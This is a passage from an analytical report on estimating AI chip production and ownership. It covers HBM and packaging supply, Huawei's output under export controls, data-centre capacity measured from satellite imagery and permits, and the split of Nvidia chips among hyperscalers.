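In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder for memory was about $2.65 billion in a market of $7.5 billion. (Epoch AI gives the remainder's share as 36% in its methodology and about 38% in its FAQ.) On 2 December, the US government announced a ban on selling advanced HBM to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. At 16 GB a stack and $12–15 per gigabyte, they would have cost $1.3–1.7 billion, or at least half of the remainder. In the next quarter, with the ban in force, the remainder fell to about $940 million,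 or 15% of supply.

The stockpiling is easier to see in dollars than in percentages. The four designers used 64–68% of the memory throughout 2024, so other buyers were already taking about a third before the rush. But the market grew by half between the third and fourth quarters, so that third was worth about $1 billion more in the fourth quarter. Other buyers' share then fell to 15%, which is stronger evidence that many of those purchases had been Chinese, although timing errors make any single quarter less reliable than a full year.

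### How independent is the check?

The demand side of the model starts from the sales estimates it is supposed to check. If those estimates are too low, the estimated use of parts will also be too low, and the missing chips will just make the remainder larger.

The sales model found about 460,000 fewer Blackwell chips than Nvidia reported. The missing chips would have needed about $1.3 billion of memory if they were all B200s, or $2 billion if they were all B300s. The remainder for memory in 2025 was about $3.5 billion, which is enough for either count, so the component model can't determine which count is right.

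This check is better at detecting overestimates than underestimates. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI finds about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated use of memory exceeds the supply, and almost no chance that their estimated use of packaging does. If the sales estimates had been 30% too high for all four designers, they would have failed this test. An error that size for only one of the smaller designers might have gone undetected, since Amazon, for example, used only about 6% of the memory.

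Outside estimates give the model some independent support. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with 187,000 in the model. For Google's TPUs, JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers, compared with 51,000 in the model, but its figure covers everything made through Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. The research firm TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68%, one percentage point below the model's figure. However, the analysts don't publish their full methods, and they use the same earnings reports as everyone else, so their estimates may not be fully independent.

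One way to avoid the circularity is to estimate the number of chips from the supply of memory. Epoch AI did this for 2026 and estimated that Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. That seems plausible, since it is about three quarters of the 30 million H100e that all makers would sell if growth continued at its recent rate. But the calculation assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM, and any error in that share causes a proportional error in the chip count.

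### How many chips does Huawei make?

Huawei's revenue reveals little about its AI chips, so evidence from parts matters much more for Huawei than for Nvidia. Most analysts think Huawei shipped 400,000 to 450,000 of the older Ascend 910B in 2024, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. Analysts' estimates for 2025 and 2026 differ widely.

The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was 200,000 chips, and the investment firm Bernstein's was 700,000. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a median case and a deliberately high one.

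| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – |
| Bloomberg (910C only) | about 300,000 | about 600,000 |
| McGuire | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI relied heavily on SemiAnalysis's figure, which came with far more detail than the others, so the last two rows are not separate evidence for 2025. The Commerce Department's number may cover only chips made entirely from Chinese parts. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. In their 2025 analysis, however, Patel and colleagues give 805,000 for that year and write that Chinese-made memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910Cs in 2026.

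### Processor dies are probably not the limit

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the chips that Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed only 2.5 million dies. TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend shipped in those two years, so we can infer almost nothing from the number of finished chips about how many dies China can make itself. McGuire suspects that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs came from SMIC, China's leading foundry, but Patel and colleagues think SMIC was already making them in volume.

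They estimate SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month, but they probably meant millions a year, because only about 1.5 million dies of the 910C's size would fit on that many wafers, even with no defects. SMIC's yields aren't public, but all the analysts describe them as worse than TSMC's.

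Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is easier to make because its two dies are only about 400 mm² each. With the same density of flaws as before, 35% of the dies would work, and a wafer would supply enough for 24 chips instead of seven. The 950's rated speed is also lower than the 910C's, which McGuire takes as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make powerful chips in China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies to improve yields, which is consistent with McGuire's explanation.

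At these rough yields, the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would need about 11,000 wafers a month. That is less than a fifth of SMIC's estimated capacity, so yields would have to be several times worse before dies became the bottleneck. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other companies, but it seems to have enough capacity.

### The memory budget

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up its sources of memory. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of China's 13 million stockpiled stacks. Making about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025 used 1.5 million and 6.1 million of them, including those lost in packaging. The rest would be enough for

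$$\frac{(13 \times 0.8 - 1.5 - 6.1) \times 0.8}{8} = 0.28 \text{ million}$$

or 280,000 more 910Cs. This number is fragile because it is a small difference between large guesses. If Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile, it would have enough left for only 150,000.

Memory smuggled in 2025 adds another 150,000 chips, because it let Huawei save some of the stockpile for later. Epoch AI inferred the amount from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and calls the estimate highly speculative. The full budget for 2026 follows.

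| Source of memory | Chip | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, slower memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

This explains most of the disagreement with Patel and colleagues, who expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. The two estimates are close for chips with Chinese-made HBM, partly by coincidence, because a 950DT uses half as many stacks as a 910C. But half of the chips in the newer estimate have no HBM. Patel and colleagues considered such chips in 2025 but dismissed them because slower memory is unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. Huawei nevertheless designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

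Huawei's estimated output depends heavily on whether the 950PR is counted as a full AI chip. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 2026 production to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4% of Nvidia's. The 950PR accounts for more than 40% of Huawei's total, but its memory is half as fast as the 910C's, and H100e doesn't measure memory speed.

Chinese-made HBM should matter more after the stockpile runs out. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches these rates only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese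 HBM, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in HBM, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of two.

Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales, including up to 300,000 of its Siyuan 590 and 690. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs scarce HBM. Under the assumptions above, the part of the HBM stockpile that didn't go to Huawei could support about 270,000 Siyuan 590s beyond those Cambricon has already made. CXMT's remaining output would be enough for about 85,000 more. Cambricon could just about reach 300,000, but only if it got nearly all of this memory, which Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers also want.

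## Measuring data centres from power, permits and satellite images

Running chips need electricity and give off heat, and much of the equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat stands outdoors. An outsider can therefore estimate how many chips a data centre holds without going inside:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{facility power}}{\text{PUE} \times \text{watts per installed chip}}$$

Facility power is the maximum power the whole site can draw. Dividing it by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the IT power, which is what remains for computing equipment after cooling and other building loads. The watts per installed chip include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network.

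Take OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI puts the facility power of each building at 147 MW. With a PUE of 1.4, about 105 MW is left for IT equipment. An installed Nvidia B200 needs about 2,080 W, so the building has room for about 50,000 of them, or 126,000 H100e. Eight such buildings, the number planned for the campus, would hold 1.01 million H100e, and Epoch AI lists 1.02 million for the whole site. (Both figures come from the same method, so this isn't a test of it.)

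### Finding a site

Most searches start with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found large buildings, which they recognised because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

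From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, but it usually has rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often in its own building, which makes it harder to spot.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but coarse. They show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

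Land area is a poor guide to capacity. Epoch AI measured the Abilene campus at 3.5 square kilometres and Colossus, xAI's first large site in Memphis, at 0.39. Abilene has nine times the land, but its eight buildings, at 147 MW each, need only about four times the 300 MW that Colossus needed in March 2025.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies. This makes it harder for others to repeat and check the work.

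### Estimating power

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling system has to be about as large as the IT load. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

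The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by the PUE at peak load, which it assumes is 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

Permits provide a separate estimate of facility power. Backup generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, in which case their combined capacity is close to the facility power. But this method is becoming less reliable, especially for the largest AI data centres, some of which have much less backup power than they use at their peak. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater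 site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

An analyst using someone else's power figure has to find out what it measures. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses total facility capacity and notes that industry datasets commonly report power this way. Treating facility capacity as IT power would overstate the number of chips by 20–40% at the PUEs above. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average, so dividing average electricity consumption by the watts per chip would understate the number by 20–40%.

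Opening dates need checking too. SynMax, a company that sells data on energy and infrastructure, flew a thermal camera over two 30 MW Microsoft buildings in Virginia on 16 December 2025. An industry database listed their start date as 28 November, but SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* reports that construction was still under way. Satellites can also take thermal images, such as one published by SatVu (2025) with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which shows the cooling systems and substations of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. That site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, though, so heat is evidence that computers are running, but not that they are running AI.

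### How accurate are the power estimates?

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a direct test of the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these features Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 W of heat:

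$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}$$

The estimate is within 1% of the permit, but this comparison checks only the estimate of cooling capacity, not the later steps to IT power and chips.

Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and calls its estimates near-perfect in both. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of less certain reference values, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate for a site is 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW.

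Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's researchers mistook a set of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed an error that produced a more plausible number.

The best protection against error is to use several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, based on power reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

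*Trends in AI Supercomputers* worked in the other direction, estimating power from known chips, and found a correlation of 0.97 between its estimates and the owners' figures. The correlation shows that bigger systems got bigger estimates, but not that the estimates are accurate, because it would be the same if every estimate were 40% too high. Owners had reported power for only 15% of the systems, and only some of those figures included cooling.

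### Calibrating watts per chip with CoreWeave

The last step of the conversion requires data from a company that has disclosed both its chips and its power. CoreWeave disclosed both in a March 2025 filing, before it went public.

| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| Added in 2024 | 197,000 | 290 MW |

This works out at 1,472 W per added GPU. Almost all of them must have been H100s or H200s, because these made up 95% of the GPUs that Nvidia sold that year, and CoreWeave didn't deploy the next generation until early 2025. Epoch AI compared the result with server specifications. An H100's share of its server's power is 1,275 W, including 700 W for the chip itself. Adding 14% for networking and other IT equipment gives 1,454 W, about 1% below CoreWeave's figure.

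Some of this agreement is luck. If CoreWeave rounded its power to the nearest 10 MW, the true figure could be between about 1,420 and 1,520 W. Even the ends of that range are close enough for most purposes.

The calculation also assumes that CoreWeave reported IT power, which the filing's numbers support. If the reported power had included cooling and other loads at a PUE of 1.2, only 1,227 W per GPU would have been left for IT equipment, less than the specified power of the servers alone.

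*Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplied every chip's rated power by 2.03 to allow for the rest of the system. This gives 1,421 W for an H100, which is close to CoreWeave's figure. For a B200 it gives 2,436 W, but Epoch AI derives only 2,080 W from the specifications of Nvidia's 72-chip rack. An analyst who applied the 2.03 multiplier to the power of a building full of B200s would underestimate the number of chips by 15%.

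### When the mix of chips is unknown

In 2025 CoreWeave kept reporting its power every quarter but stopped reporting its number of GPUs. Its capacity rose from 360 to 850 MW, but how many chips that increase represents depends on the type of chip.

| Chips added in 2025 | Watts per chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100 or H200 | 1,472 | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| All B200 | 2,080 | 236,000 | 589,000 |
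| All B300 | 2,258 | 217,000 | 543,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimated mix | about 1,980 | 247,000 | about 530,000 |

Assuming that all the chips are H100s would overstate their number by about a third, but understate their total computing power by more than a third.

Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the delay between sale and installation fell from one quarter at the start of the year to about five weeks by the end. The resulting 90% interval for chips added is narrow, at 237,000 to 258,000, but it doesn't allow for CoreWeave having bought a different mix. That seems likely enough, since CoreWeave was among the first to install new Nvidia chips.

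Epoch AI checked the estimate of 781,000 H100e for CoreWeave's fleet in two ways. The first check compared revenue. At typical rental prices and with 80% of the chips in use, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This is reassuring, although the prices and the 80% are assumptions. The second check used the Abilene data centre, which Epoch AI estimates had 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would hold 734,000 H100e, which is also close to the estimate.

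The Abilene check is less convincing. Abilene uses Blackwell chips, while about half of CoreWeave's chips were older and gave less compute per watt, so their ratios of compute to power shouldn't have matched. Epoch AI's later figures for Abilene give about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. With that ratio, the same check would give 1.05 million H100e for CoreWeave.

For most sites, the owner and the opening date are the only clues to which chips are inside. If a Microsoft data centre was running by the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes it contains B200s. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations. Epoch AI bases these assumptions on its estimates of which chips each company owns. Some of those estimates are based on data centres, so it uses only the ones that have another source, to avoid circular reasoning.

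The conversion also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Together, these trends imply that compute per megawatt at the largest sites grows by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* forecasts even faster growth in compute per megawatt at that site, with power rising from 237 to 395 MW and compute from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028. Most of the added compute has to come from better chips, which satellite images of the building can't show.

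Suppose an analyst estimates a site's IT power at 100 MW and doesn't know whether it contains H100s or B200s. The site could have about 48,000 H100e if the true power is 71 MW and the chips are H100s, or 168,000 H100e if the true power is 140 MW and the chips are B200s. The date and the owner usually narrow this down, but an estimate for one building can easily be wrong by half.

### What share of the world's compute the datasets cover

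For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues looked for systems through automated Google searches rather than satellite images. They searched for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 12 days at a time from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, producing about 2,500 possible systems. The team checked these by hand, added systems from existing lists, and kept those with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of their time. This left 501 systems for 2019–2025.

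The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. Coverage varied widely by chip and company. The dataset included 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and about 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and have a reason to publicise large installations, whereas Google had little to gain from describing its own. Even among the 25 largest known training runs, only about half could be matched to a system in the dataset.

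Epoch AI still maintains this list of clusters, but its newer data-centre dataset now covers much more of the world's compute. Epoch AI announced the dataset in November 2025, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, with 13 sites, all in the United States. By the end of March 2026 the dataset covered 26% of the world's AI compute, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis from June. In September the share was 44%, across 86 sites. The latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45%, and by the end of that month the dataset had 99 sites.

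The 90% interval for the latest share is 30% to 78%, so the dataset could be missing between 22% and 70% of the world's compute. The share is hard to estimate partly because nobody knows the world total. In March, Epoch AI divided 5.2 million H100e at the known sites by 20.2 million worldwide, which is roughly everything sold by the end of 2025, giving a coverage of about 26%. If chips take two quarters to go live instead of one, only about 16 million were running and the coverage was 33%.

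Individual entries change quickly as well. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus first, with 1,037 MW of IT power, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it first.

### What the datasets miss

The 99 sites have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. If they hold 45% of the world's AI compute, and chips elsewhere are about as efficient, the missing sites have about 19 GW (4 to 37 GW across the 90% interval). That is equivalent to 190 data centres of 100 MW each, and none of them need be secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, probably an undercount, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were larger than 10 MW. A few hundred medium-sized AI sites would not stand out among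 them.

Smaller sites are even harder to find. A site with 1,000 H100e draws about 1 MW, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that an outside observer could not identify it from its power use. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power around the clock. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were larger than 0.1 MW, so checking every candidate would be impractical.

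The missing sites are probably not a random sample, and this matters most for inference. Training a large model works best when tens of thousands of chips share fast connections, which favours huge new campuses that companies announce and that are easy to spot in satellite images. For inference, a company can run many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips. The copies don't need to communicate, so the company can put them wherever it has spare power, including in older buildings that also hold ordinary servers. Even when an analyst finds these shared buildings, the power method works badly because the IT power includes servers without AI chips.

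An analyst therefore can't correct for 45% coverage by roughly doubling every figure, because that would probably overstate large campuses' share of compute and understate the capacity in places better suited to inference than to training. But a site's size doesn't show which of the two it is used for, since companies also serve customers from large campuses, and Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained models across several sites.

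Some large sites are difficult to measure too. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model can't be used on them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less common as chips use more power in less space.

Coverage is especially thin in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September data were Chinese. That count reflects what researchers can verify from open sources, so it can't show on its own how much of the world's compute is in China. Citing sources publicly can also lead to their removal. Pilz and colleagues kept their method for finding Chinese systems private because some Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had since disappeared or been replaced with malware.

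## Estimating which companies own the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by starting from total sales and dividing each maker's chips among the buyers. Researchers can't work out ownership by adding up the chips in each data centre, because the data centres they have located hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

Ownership is simple to estimate for TPUs and Trainiums, because Google and Amazon, which designed them, kept them through 2025. Huawei sells almost entirely within China, so its chips go into a single Chinese category. Nvidia's chips are hard to assign, because Nvidia has many customers and its chips make up most of the world's AI compute.

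Nvidia reports what share of its revenue comes from its biggest direct buyers. In the quarter to October 2026, three of them accounted for 14%, 11% and 11%, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). But Nvidia doesn't name them, and a direct buyer can be a firm that builds servers for several owners.

### Nvidia's statements about its largest customers

Nvidia's commentary on its quarterly results is a better starting point. Nvidia attributed about 45% of data-centre revenue to "cloud service providers" in the quarter to July 2024, and about 50% to "large cloud service providers" in several later quarters. For the quarter to January 2026, it said "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%.

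The wording matters because Meta is a hyperscaler but has no cloud business. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. Nvidia's finance chief supported the second reading by referring to the "top five" customers. Meta buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre products, so if the four cloud companies bought 50% in mid-2025, all five bought about 60%. On that estimate, the five companies' share fell by several points by January 2026, but it would seem to have barely changed if the two statements were treated as equivalent.

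Nvidia itself has to estimate these percentages, from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

### Dividing the revenue among five companies

Bloomberg analysts estimated that through January 2025 Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Total revenue includes gaming chips, which these companies presumably don't buy in large numbers. Data-centre products made up about 88% of the total in 2024, so dividing these percentages by 0.88 gives each company's share of data-centre revenue.

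The research firm Omdia counted chips instead, putting 2024 purchases at 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. These numbers are too low to fit the estimate of Nvidia's total sales, perhaps because they cover only part of the year, so Epoch AI used only their ratios. It scaled them to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which is roughly Bloomberg's total with an allowance for Oracle. That gives 18% for Microsoft and 8.4% for Meta, close to Bloomberg's figures. The split among companies is therefore similar in both sources, but Omdia's data doesn't independently confirm the total, because Epoch AI based that on Bloomberg's.

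No comparable analyst figures were available for 2025, so Epoch's team adjusted the 2024 shares until they roughly fitted Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. The table also shows how much each company would have spent if these shares applied to Nvidia's $194 billion of data-centre revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026.

| Company | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Implied Nvidia spending | Capital spending in 2025 |
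|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | $41 billion | about $110 billion |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | $25 billion | $72 billion |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | $17 billion | highest of the five |
| Google | 8% | 9% | $17 billion | about $90 billion |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | $15 billion | about $35 billion |

The 2025 shares of the four cloud companies add up to 46–47%, a little below Nvidia's "approximately 50%", partly because the annual averages include the weaker final quarter. The estimate for Oracle may also be too low, since analysts have published less about it than about the others.

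Press reports are useful mainly for ruling out extreme values. In January 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Each order was worth at least about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year, so it seems unlikely that Amazon or Google bought much less than that, although some of the four companies cancelled or delayed orders when the racks overheated. Other reports are harder to use. The *Financial Times* wrote that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for the Abilene campus. That is $100,000 per chip, about twice the usual price including networking.

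### Checking the shares against capital spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Companies report it every quarter but don't say how much goes to AI chips. Microsoft and Meta are the easiest to check because they rely mostly on Nvidia.

Epoch AI divided each company's implied Nvidia spending by its capex. The ratio rose quickly in 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024, as one would expect while AI took up more of the budget. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, its ratio would have fallen, even though AI was presumably driving the increase in its capex. A 13% share gives a ratio of 35%, which looks more plausible.

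The case for raising Meta's share isn't strong, though. A separate model, which estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex, gives 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Meta's own plans imply a slightly higher share. In January 2024 it said it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, or about 12.5% of estimated Hopper sales, but it never confirmed that it did. These checks are precise enough to reveal a share that was wrong by half, but not to show whether Meta's was 11% or 13%. In 2025 that difference was worth almost $4 billion, enough to buy roughly 200,000 H100e.

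The check is weaker for companies that design their own chips. Google's capex was about $18 billion higher than Meta's in 2025, but Google paid $12–13 billion for TPUs alone, and the servers and buildings for them probably cost several times as much. So Google probably bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, but its capex doesn't show how much less. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses for its retail business, which weakens the check further.

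Leasing also complicates the comparison. Oracle rents its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment, while other companies' capex also pays for construction. The Nvidia spending implied by the table is only about 40% of Oracle's capex, so the true figure could be higher. If Oracle had spent two thirds of its capex on Nvidia products, its share would have been 12%. More companies may come to rent data centres as Oracle does. Fortune (2026) cites a Moody's estimate that big technology companies have signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that haven't begun and don't yet appear on their balance sheets.

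### From shares of revenue to numbers of chips

Large customers get discounts, so a company that accounts for 20% of Nvidia's revenue receives slightly more than 20% of the chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

Let $P$ be the full price, $d$ the discount and $h$ the hyperscalers' share of the market. Hyperscalers pay $P(1-d)$ and everyone else pays $P$, so the average price is

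$$h \times P(1-d) + (1-h) \times P = P(1 - hd)$$

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price gives the number of chips they receive per dollar, compared with the average:

$$\text{factor} = \frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With $h$ at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06. Hyperscalers therefore get 3–6% more chips per dollar than average. This advantage is smaller than the discount because hyperscalers make up half the market, so their discount also lowers the average price.

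With the discount, Microsoft's 21% of revenue corresponds to about 22% of the chips. (This excludes the weaker models that Nvidia makes for China, which American hyperscalers don't need.) Of the 2.54 million Blackwells in the sales model up to October 2025, Microsoft would have received about 555,000, or 1.4 million H100e. If Nvidia's total of 3 million is right, Microsoft would have received about 655,000. An error in total sales can therefore change the estimate much more than the discount does.

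The calculation also assumes that every hyperscaler bought the same mix of Nvidia chips. A rough check supports the estimate for Oracle, at least. It implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene, its largest site, had about 250,000 installed by September. Half of Oracle's new chips could plausibly have gone there, since the site serves OpenAI, Oracle's biggest cloud customer.

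AMD's chips are harder to assign to owners. Omdia estimated that Meta bought half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft bought 30%. Epoch AI considers these estimates to be at the high end and gives Meta a range of 30–60% for 2025.

### Holdings at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total and more than any other company. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The table combines this estimate with the others, using a world total of 20 million H100e.

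| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

The rows don't all cover chips at the same stage of deployment. CoreWeave's figure combines 781,000 H100e estimated from its power capacity with about 70,000 that it had probably bought but not yet installed. The figure for xAI comes mainly from the capacity of its two Memphis data centres, so it leaves out most chips not yet installed.

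The five hyperscalers together own around 60% of Nvidia compute. Their share of all AI compute is higher because Google owns all TPUs and Amazon owns all Trainiums. Epoch AI put this share at about two-thirds in its newsletter and later at 71% for the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The April 2026 correction to the double-counting of Oracle's chips probably explains the difference between two-thirds and 71%. If the hyperscalers owned 14.2 million H100e, that was 71% of a world total of 20 million, but 68% of a total that mistakenly included an extra million. The cut to the Trainium2 estimate doesn't explain the difference, because Epoch AI made it in March, before launching the ownership data.

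Smuggled chips shouldn't affect the 71% either. Nvidia had sold them, so they were in the world total before Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate on 30 April. Epoch AI assumes that they came from smaller buyers rather than the hyperscalers, so counting them as Chinese only reduces the "everyone else" category. That assumption could be wrong, but the hyperscalers' share wouldn't change much unless they had lost hundreds of thousands of chips.

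If anything, the 71% is slightly too low because it leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips. Epoch AI says these companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

### Nvidia's new categories

The ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, but Nvidia has published more about its customers since May 2026, when it began dividing its data-centre revenue into two parts. One part, "Hyperscale", covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies (Nvidia, 2026), so it includes Meta. The other covers AI clouds, industry and enterprises. In August, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and revised the earlier quarters to match.

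The table compares the earlier statements with Hyperscale's share in Nvidia's May figures and in the revised ones.

| Quarter ending | Statement at the time | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers, about 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
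| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

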